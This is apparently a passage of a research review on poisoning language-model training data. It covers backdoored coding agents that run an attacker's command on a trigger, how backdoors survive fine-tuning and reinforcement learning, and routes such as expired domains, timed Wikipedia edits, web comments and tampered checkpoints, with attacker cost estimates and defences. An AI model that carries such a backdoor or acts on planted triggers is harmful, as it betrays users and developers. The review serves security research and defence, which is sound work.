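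On a single request, the largest agent produced the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 independent tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts, and the agent produced the command in about 17% of its answers to them.

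Hu and colleagues prefer pass@32 because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But pass@32 repeats the same request 32 times, whereas real users would send different ones. With a 1.8% chance per answer, the attack would succeed on at least one of 32 randomly chosen requests about 44% of the time. For the rare trigger, pass@32 therefore overstates the risk of a single request but understates the risk of repeated use.

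The increase with size is clear in both measures for the ordinary trigger. For the rare trigger, the ranges overlap so much that three seeds are weak evidence of a trend. The paper reports an increase with size in every configuration, but demonstrations with the rare trigger gave rates at or near zero in all three models, so they showed no real trend.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning changed little in the agent study, and the result was similar in a study of larger models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a developer starts from a model that somebody else has backdoored. They trained a backdoor into three coding models until it worked on 100% of test inputs, then trained the models further with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

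| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning left what remained intact. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so one percentage point is a single answer. In another test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why the rate rose or whether it would happen again.

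Different starting points may explain why fine-tuning appears to have had opposite effects in the studies by Zhan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that already worked in the agent's own format, so fine-tuning could only weaken it. In Hu and colleagues' models, fine-tuning may have weakened the planted rule while also teaching the model the format for using it, and the published rates show only the net effect.

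The starting success rate of 100% is also much higher than someone who only plants web pages could expect. An attacker with full control of the model can also make the planted behaviour more durable. When the researchers prepared a version of the 7-billion-parameter model to resist later training, the attack still had a 76% success rate after both stages.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a planted behaviour if the behaviour earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a habit of consulting a server that the attacker controls. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers. But the server's answers scored better than the models' own, so clean reinforcement learning rewarded the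 habit. The rate rose to 40–98% on the kinds of prompt used in training and to 13–30% on other prompts.

The attack failed when the initial poisoning was too weak. When 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not bring out the behaviour in a version without a trigger. The attack also required the models to have internet access during training. Lai and colleagues did not poison pretraining data, so it is unknown whether a few web documents could plant the behaviour strongly enough. Still, a developer who tested these models just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost nothing wrong.

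The server could also change what the model says when it isn't consulting the server. In one experiment, the server's replies promoted a particular brand during training, and Qwen3-8B's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the promotion as an attempt to make it advertise a product and refused to copy it. But Haiku still learned to send users' questions to the server, so strong safety training can block one payload and miss another.

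### A preference that faded more in larger models

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short questions and answers, with no trigger, that favoured one company or product over its competitor in each of three pairs. The fine-tuning did not include preference training or reinforcement learning.

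The preference measure compares the probability each model assigned to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how much more often poisoned models preferred the attacker's choice than clean models of the same size, in percentage points, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
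|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The test used only 20 new prompts for each pair of competitors, so the difference between the last two rows means little. But the overall decline also appeared with two other poison formats. When the poison was plain prose, the smallest model kept about half of the effect and the largest kept none.

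In these experiments, larger models learned the preference at least as well as smaller ones but kept less of it after fine-tuning. Less exposure to poison does not explain the loss. At each poison rate, the datasets grew with the models, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

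### Why the trends point in opposite directions

The two trends cover almost separate ranges of model size. Graf and colleagues found most of the decline between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while the smallest model in the agent study had 600 million. Above that size, Graf and colleagues have only two noisy data points, which do not show a decline. Zhang and colleagues planted similar preferences in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear trend. The effect of size on a planted preference might therefore level off near the size where the agent study begins.

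The payload is probably part of the explanation too. Clean chats may well include requests for fair comparisons, and a larger model may be better at generalising from them to companies the chats never mention. Clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the payload. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of model size depended on the payload, even with the same models and post-training.

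But a trigger alone does not make a planted behaviour last. The demonstrations in the agent study also used triggers, and the behaviour they planted barely survived in models of any size. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which is closer to demonstrations than to declarations. Nobody has tested whether a preference planted through declarations, such as documents stating that assistants recommend one company, would last longer in a large model than in a small one.

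A general tendency can survive some post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained with positive discussion of AI remained better aligned than a baseline after both received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. This was not an attack, and a developer can add much more text of this kind than an outsider could, but the result is evidence against the idea that post-training erases any behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger.

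The studies also use different measures. Comparing the probabilities of two answers can detect a preference too slight for a user to notice, whereas the agent had to write a whole command correctly. A small model might learn the rule but fail to reproduce the command, so some of the increase with size could reflect better memory or writing rather than better persistence. The increase appears in both pass@32 and pass@1, so the choice between them cannot explain it. In the other study, the shift that remained after fine-tuning also shrank, from 7.4 points to 2.6, so the decline is not just a result of dividing by the effect before fine-tuning.

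The studies also differ in how many tokens they used per parameter. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the ratio fell from about 167 in the smallest model to 59 in the middle one and 25 in the largest. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to later changes. If this also applies to backdoors, the smallest agent may have lost more of its backdoor because it was trained on more tokens per parameter, not because it was smaller.

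That explanation is uncertain, because Springer and colleagues observed the effect in a one-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens, which is far more tokens per parameter than in the agent study. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) suggests the opposite. It reports that models tend to keep what they learned in pretraining when later training pulls them away from it, and this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

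Hu and colleagues ran a few models at nearly equal ratios, about 24 to 25 tokens per parameter. They trained each with a single seed on 50,000 poisoned documents, using declarations and the rare trigger. After post-training, the pass@32 rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Pass@32 did not rise steadily with model size, but the poison rate fell from 0.07% to 0.01% as the datasets grew, and results in the main experiment varied so much between seeds that this pattern could be due to chance.

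Research on ordinary forgetting is also inconclusive. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models can lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress during fine-tuning and that larger models keep more, which fits the agent study. *CapTrack* (2026) compared many abilities before and after post-training and found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Both studies concern skills and knowledge that appear throughout the training data, whereas a backdoor is a rare association that post-training may never affect.

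These experiments do not separate the effects of size range and payload, so the safest conclusion is that larger models kept more of a declared, triggered command between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Three model sizes give little basis for extrapolating to a trillion parameters, which is 250 times the largest size tested.

### Similar amounts of poison, very different results

The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor contained 420,000 tokens. In one test on the 4-billion-parameter agent, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 shorter documents totalling about 500,000 tokens. The amounts of text were similar, but the results were very different.

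| Study | Payload | Poisoned tokens | Training before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Pretraining only | Clear effect in models up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Fine-tuning and preference training | Clear effect in models up to 7 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent's command | 500,000 | All three stages | Pass@32 1.4%, pass@1 0.07% |
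| Hu and colleagues | Agent's command | 100 million | All three stages | Pass@32 20.0%, pass@1 4.0% |

Both agent rows use declarations, the rare trigger and one seed. The 1.4% is the 14 of 1,000 prompts that produced the command at least once, and the 0.07% is about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the backdoor seems to have barely survived.

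The payload is a more likely reason for the gap than damage from post-training. Gibberish survived two of the three post-training stages with only about twice as much poison, and the third stage, reinforcement learning, did little to weaken the backdoor in the agent study. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the agent must reproduce one particular command in a format it never saw in the poison. The form of the poisoned documents could also matter, since Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as chats and Souly and colleagues did not.

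The well-known figure of 250 documents did not carry over to the agent. Hu and colleagues tried it in five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, and the command never appeared after post-training. Even the ordinary trigger, which was very effective at the full dose, gave 0% with 2,500 documents in the two smaller models. They published no run with that trigger and dose in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it would have had the best chance of working.

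The smallest number of poisoned documents that gave an agent a backdoor of any real strength was 50,000, which is 200 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed and about 24 times as much text. This result came from a single run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had a pass@32 rate of 20.8% and a pass@1 rate of 2.2%.

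## Whether outsiders can get poison into training data

To poison a model's pretraining data, an outsider has to put text on a website. The text must then stay up until a crawler collects it and get past the developer's filters. Two studies have measured parts of this route without putting any poison on the live web. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could have taken over small parts of several popular datasets. Graf and colleagues estimated in 2026 how often text posted in ordinary comment sections would reach a training corpus.

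### Buying expired web addresses

Some datasets are only lists of links. Their creators can't distribute the content because of its size or for legal reasons, so each developer downloads it from the original websites, where it may have changed since the list was made. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the old links. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's creators and its later users see different content.

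The team examined ten such datasets, all lists of images. In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. The well-known figure of $60 is the 2023 price of controlling 0.01% of a dataset for a year, or about 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

The researchers bought some of the expired domains and counted the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they sent back only an error message. They then tested the effect of poisoning by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of one dataset and training an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

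The attack was cheap and practical, but it worked on images. Developers of language models mostly use text that a crawler has already saved, so buying a domain afterwards doesn't change the saved copy. The attacker would have to own the domain when the crawler next visits, and the new page would still have to pass the filters.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

The team's other attack is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but they can't undo it in a snapshot that already exists. An edit that is live for only a few minutes can therefore stay in the training data for good if the snapshot captures it.

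The snapshot process went through the articles in a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how fast volunteers undo edits. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would have ended up in a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

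At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. A program could easily make that many, but they would be very noticeable to Wikipedia's volunteers, and the researchers expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real success rate lower. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that someone could poison a few articles than that they could poison hundreds.

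### What changed after 2023

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. The dataset's creators publish a hash for each image, and the developer discards every download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, the maintainers added hashes to six of the datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

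A hash helps only if somebody checks it. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images ignored the hashes. Checking can also reject harmless images, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Perhaps for this reason, three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

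For Wikipedia, the team suggested taking the snapshot of articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would have about a 90% chance (1 − 2.5/24) of missing the snapshot. Another option is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the amount left in the snapshot to a fifth. The researchers told Wikipedia about the weakness and both remedies but do not report that it adopted either.

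Neither kind of fix protects Common Crawl much. A hash can show that a page hasn't changed since the crawler saved it, but not that the page was free of poison then, and no volunteers check the whole web. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only content that appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them, but they leave the details to future work.

### From a comment section to a training corpus

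Common Crawl matters far more than Wikipedia by volume. Graf and colleagues note that it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. They looked for a way to add text to many ordinary web pages at once and settled on comment sections, which let strangers write on pages they don't own. They then estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three rates:

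P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters),

where each rate applies only to what is left after the one before.

For the first rate, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with questions and answers averaging about 37 words. They then ran a standard program that extracts a page's main text and drops menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

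The third rate comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked websites let through 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter, which mainly removed pages that weren't in English, kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept about 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471).

The inclusion probability is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attacker would need to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages to get an average of 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

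| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | 190,000 |
| Pages that have comments | about 6,500 |
| Pages where the extracted text includes the poison | about 4,600 |
| Pages that pass the filters | about 250 |

The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments in those 190,000 attempts, because 96.6% of the pages have nowhere to write. If the pages succeed or fail independently, the number that survive will usually be between about 220 and 280, so chance adds little uncertainty compared with the three rates.

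### How far the estimate could be wrong

The first rate is probably the least reliable. Attackers can't necessarily post on a page just because it has comments. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. Even those websites may have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in the saved page, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. Also, 372,883 is twice the total number of pages scanned for the 3.4% figure, so the two counts clearly used different samples, and it's hard to know how well 3.4% describes the whole crawl.

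The team posted test comments only on private copies of a blogging system on their own computers, where they confirmed that the text survived extraction. They did not run a live test, so they did not measure how many comments would stay up on real websites until a crawler arrived.

The filtering rate applies to one pipeline. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe their filters in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation, and their crawlers may visit different pages. A stricter pipeline would lower the estimate. But the estimate assumes that the attacker picks pages at random, and much of the loss comes from pages that would never have passed, such as those in other languages. An attacker who avoided such pages would lose fewer. Developers of open corpora publish their sources and tools, which could help an attacker choose pages, but nobody has measured by how much.

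The target of 250 may also be too low for short comments. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37 words has about 50. Supplying the same amount of text would take 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempted pages. This somewhat overstates the difference, because part of each of their documents was ordinary text, and most of a page with a poisoned comment would be too. But nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, and the comments that Graf and colleagues tested in the filters were readable opinions with no trigger.

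The paper points out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in Common Crawl that has comments. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of a finished corpus, after filters have removed most of the crawl.

### Why advertisements failed

Advertisers also put their own text on other people's pages, and can reach a huge number of websites by paying an advertising network. Graf and colleagues found that this route doesn't work for attackers.

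The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Web pages fill these slots by running a program when somebody opens them in a browser, but Common Crawl saves pages without running their programs. The researchers then reopened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run them. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents browsers keep apart from the page's own text. About 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but all the text they inspected was automatic search suggestions or stray program code, and none came from an advertiser.

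Other proposed routes could fail in the same way. Anyone viewing these pages in a browser would have seen the advertisements and might have assumed that a crawler would collect them too.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time, then checked what was left of the poison.

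| Poison | Pages tested | Poison survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the preceding text after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

In the third row, the harmful content survived on 70% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%, and the text can't plant a backdoor without its trigger. Other triggers did no better. A paraphrasing model keeps a paragraph's meaning and cleans up the rest, so it tends to keep a false claim but delete a meaningless string.

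This makes the 250-document gibberish backdoor less likely to work. It may be less effective against the declarations that Hu and colleagues used to backdoor agents, because a paraphrase might well preserve both a rule stated in prose and a trigger made of ordinary text. Nobody has tested whether it does. Rewriting also gives little protection if the developer still trains on the original pages.

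The next table shows how the estimate of 190,000 pages changes under different assumptions. The third row uses an illustrative figure for the share of comments that websites remove, and the other rows use measured rates.

| Assumption | Inclusion probability | Pages needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Attacker can post only where no account is needed | 0.03% | 840,000 |
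| Websites remove nine out of ten comments | 0.013% | 1.9 million |
| Developer rewrites the text, and the poison is a claim | 0.085% | 290,000 |
| Developer rewrites the text, and the poison is gibberish | 0.0016% | 16 million |

In the last case the attacker would have to post more than half a million comments, and more still if the earlier filters remove gibberish more often than readable text. The estimate varies by a factor of more than 80 depending on what the developer does and what the attacker wants to plant.

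### Whether filters will catch the poison

A common objection to warnings about poisoning is that developers filter their data heavily. The Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they remove most web pages anyway. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, the filters still removed 92.8% of the pages, so nearly all the poisoned pages that were removed would have been removed without the poison.

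Quality classifiers also score whole pages, so a 37-word comment barely affects the score of a long article. They measure how well a page is written rather than whether its claims are true. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold.

The team also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. The revised comments didn't survive filtering significantly more often, probably because a comment's wording hardly affects whether the filters remove it. An attacker therefore can't do much better by polishing the text, but that may not be much reassurance to a developer.

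Filters are much better at catching strange text, such as the computed poison in *Winter Soldier*, than text that reads like something a person would write. The objection therefore applies mainly to poison that looks odd.

Better defences would use information about where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text, then drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls and flag comments that have appeared since the last one. Dropping all comments would block this route completely, but it would also remove a lot of genuine conversation, which developers value as training data. Flagging new comments has a similar drawback, because it would flag genuine comments too.

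Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and look for repetitive comments. The blogging system WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. The paper does not test how well these proposals work.

Smaller languages may be more exposed. They have less text, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of it. Many of the smaller Wikipedias were also easier to poison than the English one.

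### Activists, propaganda and search results

Some people are already trying to poison AI models. A Reddit group devoted to this started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding future models false or corrupted material until they become less useful.

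Its best-known success was with the search engine DuckDuckGo, whose AI-written summary said that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. AdNews writes that the language model had absorbed the group's posts, but retrieval is a much more likely explanation, because search summaries draw on current web pages and this one repeated a false story about an event that had supposedly just happened. The mistake seemed to be gone by mid-August.

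The group's posts may also have ended up in training data, but they are unlikely to do much damage to a model's general quality, because that kind of damage depends on the poison rate. If every follower wrote 100 posts of 100 tokens, and all of them reached a dataset of 16 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.003% of it. Those 4.6 million posts would be far more than enough for a backdoor if they all paired the same trigger with the same payload, but thousands of people making up different jokes don't produce a consistent pairing.

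Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it was clearly satire. But the company uses language models to find coordinated fake behaviour and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. This suggests that an attacker who tried to hide would face more resistance than people who announce what they're doing.

State-linked networks have more resources. The best-known example is Pravda, a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims and that several cited its articles. The citations suggest that the chatbots retrieved the articles while answering. Crawlers may also have collected the articles for training, but we can't tell from answers with citations whether training on them had any effect.

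An attacker can also manipulate an assistant for weeks without touching its training data. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. To the user, this would look just like a poisoned model, but Microsoft discusses it as a form of prompt injection, and the model's parameters are unchanged.

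### Tampered downloads

Several of the most alarming reports of 2026 concern models that someone altered and then offered for download. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, ran the low-cost experiment that Priyadarshini described, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) adds that ten malicious fine-tuning examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code. Paxton-Fear controlled all the training, so the examples did not have to be picked up by a crawler, get past a filter or survive later training.

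Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. This isn't data poisoning, because it needs no training data. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

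Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on a research paper, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested the danger from poisoned checkpoints by backdooring two open-weight models and trying them in three popular coding programs. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%.

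The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor also made the models worse at coding. A short round of reinforcement learning repaired most or all of this damage but left the backdoor in place, which fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning does little to remove backdoors. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean versions on standard tests, so people would have good reason to download them. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chatbots. The attacker in their study chose all the training data and the training method, which an outsider who only controls a website can't do.

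Poisoned datasets are more relevant here, because the attacker supplies only the data and the developer does the training. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Public code is another possible source. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites an experiment that backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, and concludes that a single compromised code repository can be enough. One repository may hold enough poisoned samples, but that leaves open how often a developer would choose that repository and keep the bad files.

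The defences against tampered downloads are different too. A user can check whether somebody altered a file along the way by comparing its hash with the one the original developer published, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect its edited neurons. This may not work for models trained on poisoned data, because training usually changes many parameters slightly and may leave no small group of suspicious edits to find.

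### No known case in a frontier model

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed frontier model has a backdoor that someone deliberately planted through its training data. The closest case is probably the Gaperon models, which are much smaller. Their own developers added harmless backdoors and disclosed them.

This is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, partly because backdoors are hard to notice. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, also points out that victims don't like to publicize a successful attack and attackers have no reason to.

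One search for real attacks had a fair chance of finding any that existed. Carlini and colleagues looked through two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single such domain, owned by a domain trader who used it to show advertisements. In the other they checked a sample of the altered domains and found nothing malicious. They could search this way only because they knew what the original pictures looked like, so the same method would not work for poisoned comments, which have no harmless original for comparison.

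To prove that a chatbot has such a backdoor, an investigator would have to show that the trigger produces the payload far more often than chance would explain, with web search and saved memories switched off, and then find matching text in the training data. Anyone who can guess the trigger can try the test, but for most leading models only the developer can search the training data, because it is private. Anyone can search an open corpus such as Dolma 3 for poison, but an attacker can also study it to see exactly which pages and filters to target.

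## Whether the published results can be repeated

Researchers can repeat a poisoning experiment by rerunning the original code, trying the same design on another model, or testing the same claim under realistic conditions, with the data filters and full post-training a developer would use. Rerunning the code can reveal a mistake or a lucky result, and trying another model can show whether the finding was specific to the first. Realistic conditions are the hardest to arrange, and an attack could fail under them even if the original paper's results are correct.

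A rerun may not give the same number either. Training depends on a random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. In the agent study, Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got pass@32 rates from 24% to 84%. A team that reran the same code once and got 30% would not have refuted the published average of 52%.

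### A warning from image classifiers

For *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a University of Maryland team reran four well-known attacks on image classifiers. They first imitated the original conditions and got success rates of 69% to 92%, then changed one condition at a time.

Two of the attacks started with success rates of 92% and 88%, which fell to 51% and 19% when training also flipped and cropped the images at random, as is standard practice. Another attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% against a more widely used type of network. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on networks other than the type used to compute the poison. The attack that started at 92% worked only 7% of the time if somebody flipped the picture it was meant to make the network misclassify.

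Some of the original papers had also run very few tests. If an attack has a true success rate p and researchers run N independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For an attack that works half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 trials, as in one of the papers, and 5 points with the 100 trials that the Maryland team usually ran. Another paper had mostly tested one pair of categories, frogs and aeroplanes, and the Maryland team found that success rates changed greatly with other pairs.

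In a comparison of six attacks under common conditions, the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues succeeded 26% of the time when the model was trained from scratch with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data. The other five succeeded less than 3% of the time. On a second image collection, a different attack did best, succeeding 44% of the time. In a fine-tuning test, that attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had a copy of the victim model and 8.5% when they didn't.

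The team also held the share of poison at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend. Two of the attacks swapped rank as the dataset grew, so a comparison at one size could have favoured either. The team concluded that a percentage alone doesn't describe what an attacker can do. Souly and colleagues made a similar point about language models five years later.

These results apply most directly to computed poison such as that in *Winter Soldier*. The image attacks all relied on small, calculated changes to pictures, and changes calculated for one model can fail on another. Most poison for language models simply shows the trigger together with the payload, so less can go wrong. Souly and colleagues got similar results with several models and payloads, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But even this simpler poison is sensitive to the choice of model, trigger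 and training method.

### Benchmarks for language models

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare attacks or models on equal terms. Fu, Sharma and colleagues poisoned preference data, which few other experiments have done, and tested 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in eight scenarios. In four scenarios, the payload was to mention a particular company, politician or political topic. In the other four, it was to give answers that were worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The poison made up 3% of the data in the first four scenarios and 5% in the other four, several thousand examples each time.

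With the same recipe, the trigger raised mentions of the target by 0.7 percentage points in one model and by 82 in another, averaged over the four scenarios. The table compares the smallest and largest models the team tested in each of six families. Loss of quality is the drop in the score another model gave the answers.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Extra mentions (percentage points) | Loss of quality (points) |
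|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 → 32 | 8 → 54 | 16 → 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 → 14 | 37 → 82 | 24 → 29 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 10 → 15 | 13 → 17 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 | 11 → 9 | 20 → 25 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 24 → 27 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 | 67 → 12 | 20 → 24 |

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed, and for mentions it clearly is. But the larger model lost more quality in all six families. This isn't clear evidence that larger models learn a backdoor more easily, because their answers may have been better to begin with, leaving more quality to lose.

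The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. For one target, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) ranged from 5% to 97% across eight triggers. Phrases that looked out of place in the conversation tended to work best. Qwen 1.5 (14 billion parameters) was more vulnerable than Llama 3 to six of the triggers and less vulnerable to the other two, so a study with only one trigger could have found either model more vulnerable.

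Fu and colleagues also conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their own fitted formulas suggest otherwise. For Llama 3 and the same target, the formula is

ln f = 143r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention the target and r is the poison rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4. But a poison rate of 0.1% would raise f by only about 15%, from a starting value of 0.06%. The team varied the rate within a dataset of fixed size, so these results can't show whether the rate or the count matters.

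The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers data poisoning, direct changes to a model's parameters, steering of its internal activations, and attacks on the reasoning it writes before answering. An outsider could carry out only the first of these through training data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on backdoored models, the benchmark's results indicate that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors.

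*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that needs no trigger phrase, because the task itself triggers the poisoned behavior. For example, a poisoned model might mention a particular country whenever somebody asks for a poem. The team fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. They varied what the model had to mention (a year, an animal, a place or a person), whether it was one fixed item or any member of a category, how often it appeared in each poisoned example, and how long the answers were.

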